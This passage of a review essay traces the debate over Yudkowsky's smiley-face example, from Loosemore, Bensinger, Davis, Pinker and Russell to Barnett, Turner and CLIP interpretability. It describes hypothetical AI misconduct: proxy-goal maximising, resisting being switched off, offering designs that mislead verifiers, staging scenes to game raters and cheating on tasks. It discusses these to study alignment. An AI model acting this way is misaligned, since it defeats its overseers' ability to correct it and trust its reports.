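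The commenter answered that none of the constraints had to fail. People really do hold these views, so the AI could count every constraint correctly and find that some outweighed others. Loosemore compared the process to vision, in which thousands of clues combine to produce one interpretation of a scene. But there is usually a fact about what a scene contains, and there may be no such fact to resolve disagreements about ethics. This is a real problem for his design, though it does little to support the smiley-face scenario, since hardly anyone would favor that outcome.

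The commenter Vaniver suggested that the dispute was partly about the word "superintelligent". Loosemore used the word for a machine that is both clever and wise, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only a clever one. Cleverness is the ability to find plans that achieve a goal, and wisdom includes understanding what the people who set the goal wanted. Everyone could agree that a supremely wise AI would not misinterpret its makers. Loosemore had complained in the paper that Legg and Hutter's formal definition of intelligence let people call a mere maximiser intelligent. He was entitled to prefer the ordinary meaning, but a machine that is only clever could be just as dangerous whatever people call it.

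Another commenter, sympathetic to Loosemore, restated his case without relying on the contradiction. The commenter argued that whether an AI can revise its goals depends on how people build it. Humans show little sign of keeping one fixed goal for life, and if machines with unchangeable goals are dangerous, the simplest course is not to build them. Yudkowsky's side would therefore have to show that engineers are likely to build one anyway, by choice or by accident. A different reader warned Loosemore that flexible goals are also risky, because after enough revisions an AI might care about nothing that its makers had cared about.

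## Whether an AI that understands what people mean would act on it

The essay that Furcas recommended to Loosemore was a reply to Loosemore himself. Rob Bensinger posted it on LessWrong in 2013, before the Maverick Nanny paper appeared, and quoted an earlier attack by Loosemore on what he called the Dumb Superintelligence. Loosemore had written that a machine unable to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also not know which end of a weapon to point at its enemy, so it would be no threat. Bensinger also quoted a second critic, who thought a superintelligence was bound to know that "make paperclips" meant making them "without killing anyone", so programmers could just tell it to make paperclips in the way they meant.

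Both critics expected the machine's intelligence to solve the problem. Bensinger gave his answer in his title: the genie knows, but doesn't care.

### Knowing and caring

Bensinger begins with a man who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man reasons that the machine cannot have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, because then it would not be a superintelligence, and that it cannot hate him, because nobody built it to. He concludes that the disaster is impossible. He has overlooked the possibility that the machine understands him perfectly but has some other goal.

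Bensinger argued that a superintelligence can have an exact account of human values in its model of the world while its utility function refers to something else. Furcas later put the same argument to Loosemore.

Loosemore replied under the essay that he had been making a different point. He objected to the idea of a machine that is grossly incoherent in one area, such as human happiness, but flawlessly brilliant in every other, including outwitting the people who try to unplug it. He thought anyone who believed in such a machine had to show that it was possible. Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring shows that it is possible, but gives little indication of how likely anyone is to build one.

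### Building in "do what I mean"

Bensinger compared the second critic's suggestion with two alternatives. Programmers could teach a machine to follow the real meaning of any instruction and then tell it to satisfy people's preferences. They could instead program it to discover people's preferences and satisfy them directly, or write the preferences into the code themselves.

He did not think the critics had shown that getting an AI to understand what people mean was easier than programming in human values directly. Like Yudkowsky before him, he pointed out that somebody has to program that understanding first. Understanding meaning might be ten thousand separate problems. Interpreting a request correctly might also require much of the knowledge about human values that the programmers had hoped to avoid supplying. And a machine that understands a command can still carry it out in a harmful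 way, because the command leaves so much unsaid.

Most of these points are about what may prove difficult, and Bensinger worded them cautiously. They are weaker if a machine can learn meanings from examples without anyone defining them, and critics after 2022 focused on this point.

### The order of events

Programmers might try to postpone the problem by starting with a "seed AI", a limited first version that improves itself, and instructing it to adopt friendly goals once it is clever enough to know what "friendly" means. Bensinger answered that programmers would still have to write this instruction as code, and that the code would need some test for friendliness.

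Suppose programmers judge an AI's proposed new goals by whether people smile when the AI describes them. Years later, the AI has become superintelligent and knows exactly what the programmers meant by "friendly", but it still looks for goals that make people smile when they hear about them. The programmers must set the AI's goals while it is too limited to understand human values, and by the time it understands them, it is too powerful for anyone to correct. They cannot ask the later machine how to program the earlier one, because the later machine does not exist yet.

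Bensinger gave several reasons to expect that AI would become intelligent before anyone solved this problem. Far more people were working on intelligence than on friendliness, and intelligence helps with nearly every goal, while friendliness helps with hardly any. A seed AI that is slightly better than people at programming AIs can keep building on that advantage, but one with half-good values may make them worse when it edits them.

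The argument depends heavily on timing. If an AI understands people well for years while they can still retrain it, they can use that understanding to improve its goals. Readers of the essay argued about a version of this in which people ask an AI confined to a box to design a friendly one. One reader objected that an AI they could trust with that task would already be friendly. The reply was that people need not trust the design if they can verify it. But an AI that could produce the design might also predict how people would check it, and offer one that misled them. The period when people can still retrain the AI therefore helps only if they can reliably check work they could not have done themselves.

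### Goals behind a wall

A more fundamental objection came up in the LessWrong discussion of Loosemore's 2015 post. A commenter told Vaniver, who was defending a view like Bensinger's, that this view assumed a separate goal system, closed off from whatever the AI learns about human happiness. Loosemore had assumed a uniform machine, in which anything the AI knows can affect what it does. The commenter thought that each had reasoned correctly from his own assumption, but that the separation needed explaining, because a system that constantly updates its ideas will not keep two conflicting ideas of happiness unless someone designs it to.

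The difference is easy to write down. For an AI with walled-off goals,

U(outcome) = the number of things that the AI's original concept counts as happy people.

For an AI whose goals are connected to what it learns,

U(outcome) = the number of things that the AI's current concept counts as happy people.

If both AIs start with a crude concept of happiness that includes molecular smileys, and both later learn what people mean by happiness, the walled-off AI still gets a point for every smiley. The connected one no longer does, because its motivation improves along with its understanding. A connected design therefore wouldn't produce Bensinger's genie, which knows what people mean but doesn't care.

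The separation between what the AI understands and what it values in Yudkowsky's example came from the hard-wired values in Hibbard's 2001 plan. The objection therefore doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's criticism of the 2001 column, but it counts against using the smiley-face example as a model of AI in general.

Vaniver replied that he had not assumed a wall. An AI that finds a function called "programmersSatisfied" in its own code may take the function as the definition of satisfaction. Another commenter argued that facts about what people want don't affect an AI's actions unless something makes it care about them, and asked what would. If an AI rejected every plan that conflicted with what it knew about the normal uses of strawberries, it might also refuse to help cure ageing, because immortality conflicts with everything it knows about death.

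This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that knowledge turns into motivation by itself, but it does not rule out a machine whose engineers have deliberately connected the two. Vaniver himself asked what risk there would be if the same software both understood human values and carried out plans. One risk is that engineers connect the goal to the wrong concept, since an AI that understands people will have separate concepts of smiling, happiness and whatever its trainers reward. Another is that the concept changes for the worse and the goal changes with it, as in Yudkowsky's story of the AI that learned to call hydrogen atoms happy.

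### The admirable dead

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reached a view like Loosemore's through a different argument. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), his review of Bostrom's book, appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. Davis noticed that Bostrom used the difficulty of computer vision to suggest how hard it would be to give ethics to a machine, but assumed that somebody would solve vision.

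Davis thought that getting an AI to understand ordinary human ethics was one of the easier problems in the field. He argued that Bostrom's superintelligence would need that understanding anyway, because people are hard to manipulate if they can see that the manipulator has no morals. And if the AI understands morality, he wrote, "it is hard to see what is the technical difficulty" in getting it to behave morally.

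Davis proposed that people choose a group of admirable individuals who are now dead. The AI would read their biographies, and its makers would tell it to do nothing that most of those individuals would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the AI cannot change their preferences. Hibbard used the ratings of present-day people in his 2012 design for the same reason. Davis meant the rule only as a minimum standard, and a galaxy of smileys would clearly violate it. He did not want the AI to look for a better morality of its own, since it might conclude that humans were vermin. He would feel safer with an AI guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

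Yudkowsky's institute, by then called MIRI, published a reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, in February 2015. Bensinger almost certainly wrote it, since the author mentions having answered Loosemore in a blog post. The reply points out that a person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. It also denies that builders must solve every problem in AI before they have a superintelligence, since they could build a blind one and have it work out vision for them. Ethics is harder to delegate, because it is harder to tell whether a machine's moral judgements are improving than whether it is getting better at recognising pictures, and a moral error need not make the machine any less powerful.

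The reply then applied the argument about timing to a rule based on Gandhi's preferences. If programmers write the rule early, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves. If they wait and ask a superintelligence to do it, they need some reason to trust its answer.

Davis writes as though the AI would obey his instruction as he meant it, which is the point in dispute. Engineers might still avoid the problem of timing by first building the understanding in a machine with no power to act, then adding the rule. Hibbard attempted this with his agent that only learns. MIRI was right that an AI does not acquire morals just by studying them, but the reply gives little reason to think that a design like Hibbard's must fail.

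### "Self-refuting" scenarios

The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the smiley-face example by name in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article he adapted from the book, he lists the dopamine drip, the people in jars and the galaxy full of smileys, and calls all these scenarios self-refuting.

Steven Pinker argues that scenarios in which an AI causes disaster by misunderstanding its instructions require people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The AI must also be able to rewire brains, yet cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Pinker regards the ability to interpret what a speaker intends as part of intelligence, and concludes that a superintelligence would have it. He says a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting the lamp only in a television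 comedy.

The robot in the comedy misunderstands an order, but nobody gives Yudkowsky's AI an order in English, and Yudkowsky had accepted in 2006 that it could tell a smiley from a human smile. In a critique that *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* quotes, Phil Torres accused Pinker of attacking straw men, and on this point the charge is fair. Pinker also undermines his own argument. Earlier in the Popular Science extract, he argues that a clever machine need not want to conquer anybody, because "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". By the same principle, a machine that understands people's intentions need not want to fulfil them.

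Pinker repeated the principle in a conversation with the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). He agreed that what an agent wants and how it gets it are logically independent, but added that anyone who needs to persuade others cannot keep insisting that only their own interests count. An AI that depended on people would have a reason to consider their interests, or at least to appear to, but the AI in the smiley-face example has no such reason once it has its own nanotechnology.

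Pinker's point about testing is better. He expects engineers to develop AI in small steps and correct it as they go. This might well expose a fault that grows gradually, but it would not expose one that appears only when the AI suddenly gains new powers.

### Learning a goal by making it coherent

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen looks for a way an AI might reason from knowing what people meant to wanting it. He starts from the premise, which Bostrom shares, that nobody can write a complicated goal into code in full. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, or clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper. The AI would have to learn the rest of its goal.

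Learning, however, needs a standard of success. If an AI corrects its final goal by some standard, that standard looks like its real final goal. Without a standard, any change it makes is arbitrary. Petersen suggests that coherence could solve this problem. The AI would fill in its vague goal to fit as well as possible with everything else it believes and wants, much as people do when they work out what they really want from life. He thinks coherence can guide this process without being a goal itself.

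From there he argues in four steps:

1. A coherent AI wants its future selves to go on pursuing its goals.
2. Software can copy and change itself, so no sharp line separates the AI's future selves from other machines that carry on its goals.
3. The connection also runs backwards. The AI sees its designers as its predecessors and fills in its goal to suit what they wanted, so it makes paperclips that people can use.
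4. The designers' goals have no sharp boundary either, so the AI ends up reconciling everyone's goals, which Petersen considers very close to ethical reasoning.

Petersen cites the molecular smileys in a footnote as an example of an underspecified goal. In his view, an AI unsure whether they counted as smiles would consider why its designers wanted smiles, and would exclude them.

The third step is the weakest. An AI has good reason to want its successors to share its goals, because they can help achieve them, but it has no such reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Vaniver had made a similar point to Loosemore, observing that people happily subvert the goals evolution was directing them towards. Contraception is an example.

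The smiley-face AI's goal may also have no gaps for the AI to fill in. A trained classifier gives an answer for every image, including a molecular smiley, so once engineers have hard-wired it, the goal is complicated but complete. Petersen admits that his argument does not cover simple goals that an AI has no need to learn. For much the same reason, it does not cover a frozen classifier.

He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, noting that plausible claims are less plausible taken together. Six independent claims, each 82 per cent likely, have about a 30 per cent chance of all being true.

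### Russell's answer

*Human Compatible* (2019), Russell's book on keeping AI under control, has a chapter on the sceptics. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes Russell as saying there that he had yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that poorly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk. The words "poorly designed" make his claim easier to defend, since several critics doubted only that anyone would build such machines.

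In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on his book, Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have specified. He argues that making the machine more intelligent does not improve its objective. A self-driving car that becomes a better driver, for example, will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

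The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that any program clever enough to subvert society to achieve its goals would also understand the problems it was causing people. Russell replied that the machine may understand those problems very well. If its best plan causes them, its goals must have left out something people value, so the problems "are none of its concern".

This holds for any fixed goal that leaves something out, but not for a machine whose goal is to find out what people want and do it. Russell could accept that exception, since he calls the standard model bad engineering and wants researchers to replace it. He and the critics of walled-off goals disagree mainly about what engineers are likely to build. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, he observed that control theory and statistics, like AI, take the objective as given. This supports his fear that engineers will do the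 same with more powerful machines, though critics can answer that no system built this way has yet been a superintelligence.

Russell also doubted that people could correct a bad objective later. Davis had suggested putting a device inside a robot, out of its reach, that would cut the power or set off a small grenade. Russell thought a superintelligence would foresee any attempt to switch it off and prevent it, because it could not achieve its objective once it was off. If Davis is right that engineers could keep such a device beyond the machine's control, the AI could foresee the attempt and still be unable to stop it. But the engineers would need to have thought of everything a much cleverer machine might try.

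### Three claims about a literal-minded AI

People who argue about whether a superintelligence would be "literal-minded" may have any of three claims in mind:

- **The AI misunderstands the request.** It believes that its makers would be pleased with a galaxy of smileys.
- **The AI understands the request but has another goal.** It knows that its makers wanted happy people, and it makes smileys because they raise its score.
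- **The AI understands the request, and its goal includes what people meant.** It rejects the smileys because its makers would not want them.

Hibbard and Pinker attack the idea that the AI misunderstands what people mean. Yudkowsky and Bensinger do not rely on that idea, Russell does not need it, and Bostrom expressly allowed that the AI may understand. Only Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie leaves the matter unclear.

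Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Bensinger and Russell all argue that an AI could understand what people mean and still pursue another goal. Loosemore argues that this would be incoherent in a superintelligence, and Brooks considers it impossible. The commenter who objected to walled-off goals claims only that such an AI would need a particular design. Pinker's own principle about intelligence and goals allows for such an AI, although he overlooks this when he dismisses the smileys.

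Davis believes that engineers could give an AI the intended goal without special difficulty, and Loosemore expects his swarm design to have it. Petersen thinks a superintelligence has a modest chance of reaching that goal through its own reasoning. Bensinger and Russell agree that a machine could have the intended goal, but they deny that intelligence alone would give it that goal. Bensinger thinks its makers would have to get the goal right before the machine was able to help them.

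## What the example predicted: the dispute since language models

Bensinger's argument about timing assumed that an AI would understand people only when it was too powerful to correct. Language models made that assumption look doubtful. These neural networks learn to predict text from enormous amounts of writing, and developers then use reinforcement learning to make them helpful. If someone asks a current model whether a galaxy of molecular smileys would be a happy one, it answers no, yet it cannot build a molecular smiley and its makers can still retrain it.

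Some critics think this refutes the smiley-face example, because Yudkowsky had argued that labelled examples would not teach an AI what its makers meant by "smile". His defenders reply that this misreads him, and that he doubted only whether a machine would care what people mean, not whether it could learn it.

### The 2022 exchange about Hibbard

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed what she saw as holes in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. She compared learning human values to learning human faces, which neural networks can draw without leaving out anything important. Two long-standing LessWrong members, Jacob Cannell and Oliver Habryka, argued about this comparison in the comments.

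Habryka, who runs the site, thought the comparison was irrelevant. He said that an AI would of course learn what people value but would not care, and that he had been explaining this almost every two weeks for a decade.

Cannell answered that Habryka was confusing two kinds of learning. Cannell agreed that an advanced AI may learn about human values as part of its general knowledge of the world without coming to care about them. But Hibbard had wanted engineers to train a recogniser of happiness while machines were still weak, then install it as the AI's values. According to Cannell, Yudkowsky's objection was that the recogniser would learn something superficial, such as smiles, instead of happiness. Cannell thought that modern neural networks might learn a reasonable approximation of what people want, although he was not optimistic about Hibbard's plan as written.

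Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, supported Cannell with two passages from *Magical Categories*. In the first, Yudkowsky says that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He says the makers must transmit the boundaries of categories like "good", but no training data they can give the AI in its childhood will mark those boundaries fully. Davis took this to mean that the AI won't care about goodness because its makers can't teach it what goodness is. If labelled data can teach goodness fairly well, Davis wrote, people might still die, but for somewhat different reasons than Yudkowsky gave in 2008.

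Habryka thought the important word was "childhood". On his reading, the makers have to convey the boundary while they can still shape the AI's goals, and by the time the AI fully understands goodness, it will be too late for that. Both readings fit the sentence, but on either one Yudkowsky is saying that a young AI will not have learned the category well enough, not just that it won't care.

In the second passage, Yudkowsky mocks the idea of making a chess program by running a neural network over winning and losing sequences of moves. Zack Davis pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in much this way, from games against itself. Habryka replied that DeepMind's earlier Go program, AlphaGo, had also relied heavily on searching through moves. But DeepMind had reported that one of AlphaGo's networks, without any search, won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program that played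 like a good amateur and simulated 100,000 games before each move. Habryka accepted that a network could probably play decent chess without search.

Yudkowsky had underestimated neural networks, but chess is an easier case than goodness because its rules determine who has won. A program can therefore generate millions of correctly labelled games, while there is no such rule for deciding whether an unfamiliar kind of creature is happy.

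Habryka conceded that Yudkowsky's view might have changed somewhat between 2008 and 2013. He also thought Yudkowsky, like most people, had been surprised by how well the AIs of 2022 learned vague human concepts while remaining incompetent at many other tasks. But he denied that these AIs understood happiness, and said that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave incoherent answers about it. Better models soon made that evidence outdated.

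Habryka also argued that a system can learn its labellers' mistakes. If people watch fifteen-second videos and label those in which somebody looks happy, they will make mistakes, and a system that predicts their labels will do best if it predicts the mistakes too. It will then learn the category "looks happy to the people labelling" instead of "is happy". A powerful AI with this goal would have a reason to stage convincing scenes, and he thought the result might be surprisingly close to a universe tiled with smiley faces. A more accurate learner would not necessarily avoid this outcome, because it could also copy the mistakes more accurately.

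### Barnett's two problems

Matthew Barnett made a more careful case the following year. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, addressed Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares, a colleague of theirs at MIRI. He did not accuse them of thinking that an AI would fail to understand people. He argued that they had expected two problems to be hard:

1. Obtaining a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, in a form that people can inspect and use.
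2. Getting an AI to care about maximising that function.

Barnett thought GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was well on the way to solving the first problem. A machine that merely understands human values does not solve it, because the machine might lie or refuse to answer. But people can ask GPT-4 about an outcome and usually get a sensible judgement. In principle, engineers could then build an AI with

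U(outcome) = the language model's rating of a description of that outcome.

A galaxy of molecular smileys would presumably score very badly. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 itself cared about human values.

Barnett's best textual evidence came from Soares, who had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares called a scene from *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods a room while filling a cauldron. Barnett expected near-future AIs not to fail dramatically at such a task. He also reread Bensinger's essay about the genie, and thought the genie cares too much about the function its makers gave it and not at all about what they intended.

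Barnett showed that MIRI had treated specifying human values as a separate difficulty. But he described this problem as finding a function that an AI can safely optimise, then judged GPT-4 by whether it rates outcomes about as well as a person. A function could agree with people about every outcome they have thought of and still give its highest score to something terrible, a danger known as edge instantiation. GPT-4's low rating of smiley faces rules out only one of the possible failures.

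### The answers to Barnett

Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He distinguished what an AI can predict from what it prefers, and said MIRI had always been talking about preferences. Because human wishes are complicated, he argued, there is a lot to get into an AI's preferences, and nobody has a reliable method for doing that. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett objected that he had expressly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was refuting.

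One participant defended the distinction much as MIRI had in its reply to Ernest Davis. The participant argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, so training corrects them, but bad values need not make an AI worse at astrophysics. This is a good reason to expect an AI to acquire knowledge more easily than good values. However, reinforcement learning also corrects bad values when they lead to behaviour the trainers notice and penalise.

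In the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, another critic told Yudkowsky that everybody agreed about superintelligence and that the dispute was about weaker machines. The critic said Yudkowsky had clearly expected machines not to understand human concepts until they were almost or already superintelligent. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected an AI to reach GPT-4's level of language before it could match people at general science. But he denied that the Yudkowsky of 2008 would have considered a major part of the problem solved if he had known this would happen.

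Barnett found a comment from 2010 in which Yudkowsky applauded the remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". This suggests that Yudkowsky expected machines to understand language very late, but not that he thought language was the reason AI was hard to make safe.

Yudkowsky considered deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, bad news overall because it is so hard to see how the networks reach their answers. He thought language models were a small improvement, since engineers might be able to make readable sentences an essential part of a machine's thinking. He would rather give a superintelligence values such as having little impact on the world than let a model's picture of human moral discussion govern it. He thought such values were missing from the training text because people do not hold them. A reader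 objected that people do write about these ideas, so a language model can learn them.

A participant summarised the dispute, and Barnett accepted the summary. It said that Yudkowsky's side thinks human values are complicated, so an AI is very unlikely to end up with them by chance, while Barnett's side thinks a short piece of code can now refer to those values by telling the AI to ask GPT what is good. Bensinger answered that a short program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picked up. Lauro Langosco similarly argued that engineers could always have tried to define human values by pointing at a human, so being able to point at a language model instead changed little.

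The comparison with a telephone call is unfair in one way, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while engineers could build a language model into the AI for it to consult at every step. This makes something like Hibbard's recogniser practical. But Bensinger was right that access to a language model does not by itself give the AI the goal of following the model's advice.

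Another commenter thought the length of a goal's code mattered less than how it compared with the lengths for other goals. Suppose training favours simple goals and gives a goal that takes n bits to specify a weight of 2^−n. For an AI with little knowledge, "make people happy" might take 1,000 bits and "make people look happy" 990. For a better-informed AI, they might take only 30 and 20. The difference is 10 bits in both cases, so the odds still favour the wrong goal by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real difference, but they illustrate how good values could become easier for an AI to represent without the AI becoming any more likely to acquire them.

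A critic of MIRI argued that pessimists would have counted it in their favour if GPT-4 had been unable to help people without causing damage, so its success must count against them to some extent. That is correct, but how much it counts depends on how confidently their theory predicted failure in a machine as weak as GPT-4. The AI in the smiley-face example behaves well while it is weak, so good behaviour from GPT-4 is only slight evidence against the claim that a superintelligence would not care, but much better evidence against the claim that a weak AI could not learn the concept.

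Vojta Kovarik, who largely shared MIRI's view, thought current language models did care about people's preferences, but doubted that more powerful ones would still do so under pressure. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, without adding separate filters.

A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his claim to stress what language models do rather than what they know. They usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, whereas the machines in the old thought experiments followed a flawed goal to its logical extreme. This behavior is good evidence against expecting anything like Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie. It is weaker evidence against an AI that has the wrong goal but does what people want until it becomes powerful.

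### Pope on simple goals

In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) questioned whether AIs were likely to have such narrow goals. Yudkowsky had used the example of getting an AI to duplicate a strawberry. Pope did not think this was very hard in principle, but he would start with an AI that had broader goals and then direct it towards the strawberry. He argued that people develop many general goals as they grow up, and that the data available for training AIs contains far more examples of people with complex goals than of people devoted to a single one.

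If Pope is right, training on human data is unlikely to produce an AI whose only goal is smiles. However, the AI in Yudkowsky's example gets its single goal from Hibbard's hard-wired recogniser, not from imitating people. Pope's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that language models will become like the smiley-face AI, but it does not fix the flaw in Hibbard's plan. Even an AI with many goals could have one that is badly mistaken.

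### Turner puts the question to a language model

In 2024 a reader returned to *Magical Categories* and remarked that Yudkowsky's claim about chess had turned out to be wrong. The reader did not think this affected the main argument, but the AI safety researcher Alex Turner did. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea that "simple little words" were enough to specify a goal, and Turner replied that such words now work. He also called Yudkowsky's counting argument wrong, or at least irrelevant, because Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about which concepts learners favour. This is a fair criticism of the count as a forecast, though not as mathematics. Turner bet that a language model would not mistake a tiny molecular smiley for a smile, then asked one and reported that it answered correctly.

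Paul Crowley, another LessWrong member, replied that the model's developers had trained it to produce answers that people rate highly, and that its goal was not to maximise smiley faces. Developers often do this training with a reward model, a learned program that predicts people's ratings and supplies the reward. A model with the goal of getting high ratings would answer that smileys are not happiness, whatever its own view of them, so Crowley believed Yudkowsky would have predicted this answer.

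Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities before anyone asks the question:

| What the model is like | Chance of the right answer | Probability after a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| It has only a crude concept of happiness | 10% | 5% |
| It understands happiness but wants high ratings | 99% | 48% |
| It understands happiness and wants people to be happy | 99% | 48% |

With these invented figures, the right answer nearly rules out the crude concept but does not distinguish between the other two possibilities. Turner's test is therefore good evidence about what the model has learned but almost no evidence about its goals.

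Another commenter objected that "answers people rate highly" is itself a complicated human category. If *Magical Categories* was right, training should have given the model a distorted version of that category, which would produce strange answers in unfamiliar situations. The commenter thought the post predicted something more like Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in 2023, than like Anthropic's assistant Claude. A defender of Crowley answered that failing to work out what people rate highly would be a lack of ability, which Yudkowsky had never assumed. Yudkowsky did not assume it of his superintelligence, but he did assume that a young AI could learn the wrong category from its examples.

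A reader sympathetic to Turner added that Crowley had assumed that current training produces systems that seek reward. Turner had written at length about why he doubted this. A reward changes the network so that it behaves in certain ways, but it need not make the network want the reward. One commenter compared this to evolution, which favoured people who reproduced but gave them particular tastes and habits rather than a single desire to have as many descendants as possible.

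If Turner is right, nobody can assume that a model answers correctly only to get a high rating. Nor can anyone assume that rewarding a model for making people happy will make it want them to be happy. Yudkowsky also uses evolution as evidence that training may not produce the goals it rewards. He and Turner agree on that point but disagree about what an AI is likely to want instead.

Turner had challenged Yudkowsky on the same point under Barnett's post, asking what evidence about the inside of the network would support the claim that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not hold any. The question is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who says the model does care.

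### Later statements

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky 2007), a story in which a wish to get someone's mother out of a burning building is granted disastrously. He denied having claimed that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. He said the story was not about an AI, and that its point was how much information it takes to specify human values, which affects how hard it is to make an AI want the right things.

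In a review that ended in February 2025, LessWrong readers reconsidered Barnett's post along with other writing on the site from 2023. One reviewer found it implausible that the story about wishes was not a parable about AI. The reviewer remembered people generally believing in 2007 that only a superintelligence could extract human values, and that it would kill everyone before this was any help. The reviewer also thought *Magical Categories* really was about categories, and that Yudkowsky's defenders made him look like a bad writer with bad readers. The comments from 2008 partly support the reviewer, since Shane Legg thought Yudkowsky was discussing what an AI could learn, but Yudkowsky corrected him in the same thread.

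Yudkowsky and Soares restated their general case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that training gives AIs goals nobody chose. Carlsmith discussed their view in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He pointed out that image-recognition programs make mistakes no human would, yet can still be reliable enough to use, even on images unlike those in their training data. He thought AIs with strange motives might also be reliable enough.

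Carlsmith used his comparison to challenge the idea that a mistaken category leads to disaster. An AI could count molecular smileys as smiles and still reject any plan that involved taking over the galaxy to make them. But he considered it extremely dangerous to rely on machines smarter than people to reject such plans, and he shared Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm that anyone might have to do so.

### What Yudkowsky claimed in 2006, 2008 and 2011

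Yudkowsky made claims about learning and about caring in most of the disputed texts, but not in the same proportions.

| Passage | Learning the concept | Caring |
|---|---|---|
| The chapter, drafted in 2006 | A trained network might put smileys in the same category as smiles | A superintelligence will not correct its code just because its makers meant something else |
| Emails of June 2006 | The problem is general to learning from labels and rewards | A superintelligence can tell a smiley from a smile and still count both |
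| *Magical Categories*, main argument | Labelled examples cannot fully convey a category like "good" to a young AI | The AI will act on the category it has learned |
| *Magical Categories*, the severed face | The AI has learned "smile" perfectly | It harms people anyway, because smiles are the wrong goal |
| Reply to Legg, 2008 | An AI would learn what people approve of, but not what is truly right | It would use its knowledge to manipulate people |
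| The longer 2011 paper | The title blames the complexity of human values, but the AI's goal is already "smiles" | Being clever does not make an AI want what its makers wanted |

Yudkowsky is right that he did not predict a superintelligence too stupid to recognise a smiley. He had already ruled that out in his emails to Hibbard. But his defenders go too far if they say that the problem was only whether an AI would care. In *Magical Categories* he wrote that solving it meant leaving "the paradigm of induction on human-labeled training data", and most of the post is about why such data falls short. He had also told Hibbard that the problem was "general to supervised learning and reinforcement", in a passage that Hibbard quoted on 15 June 2006, so he cannot limit the claim to the crude networks of the time.

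Habryka's slogan, that the AI will know but not care, also leaves out a point Yudkowsky made in his reply to Legg. He wrote that an unfriendly AI would study what people could be made to believe, but would have no reason to ask what they would want if they knew all the facts and had time to reflect. It would therefore not know what was right in his sense of the word. But he thought an AI could learn most of what it needed to model morality by observing people, and that the remaining step might be fairly short if programmers helped.

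By 2011 Yudkowsky was writing about a superintelligence whose utility function was simply "smiles", and he accused Hibbard of thinking no superintelligence would be stupid enough to misinterpret its code. This fits the defenders' reading best. He added that, as far as he knew, Hibbard had still not abandoned his proposal, which was misleading because Hibbard had repudiated the hard-wired values in 2006.

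Cannell and Zack Davis therefore read the main argument of 2008 more accurately than Habryka did, though Habryka's reading fits the severed face and the 2011 paper. Language models are evidence against the main argument, because they learned to exclude molecular smileys before anyone built a superintelligence. They are an imperfect counterexample, since they learned the concept mostly from ordinary text rather than from pictures labelled "smile" and "not a smile". But an engineer following Hibbard's 2001 plan today could use a language model as the recogniser, and it would almost certainly reject the tiny pictures Yudkowsky asked about.

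## Evidence from trained systems

Turner tested the smiley-face example by asking a language model a question. Yudkowsky's original example involved a network that classifies pictures, and researchers have since looked inside such networks. They have also searched for inputs that a trained network scores too highly, as Yudkowsky's AI does when it fills a galaxy with molecular smiley faces. More recently, testers have found AI systems that cheat on a task and answer, when asked, that their users would not have wanted it. None of these studies involved a molecular smiley face or a system with anything like the power of a superintelligence.

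### Drawn faces and photographed faces

OpenAI trained CLIP, a network of simple units called neurons, to match pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined which photographs, drawings and printed words made each neuron respond most strongly.

Dozens of the neurons each respond to a particular emotion, whether it is shown in the faces and body language of people and animals, in drawings, or in written words. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to a picture of the word "joy". By contrast, a neuron that detects people in Inception, an older image network, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them.

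This comparison is some evidence against Hibbard and Legg's expectation that a more capable learner would distinguish happy faces from happy people. Here the network with the more abstract concepts groups drawings with photographs because they express the same idea. The comparison covers only a few neurons in two networks that were trained differently, but it suggests that better abstraction doesn't automatically exclude smileys.

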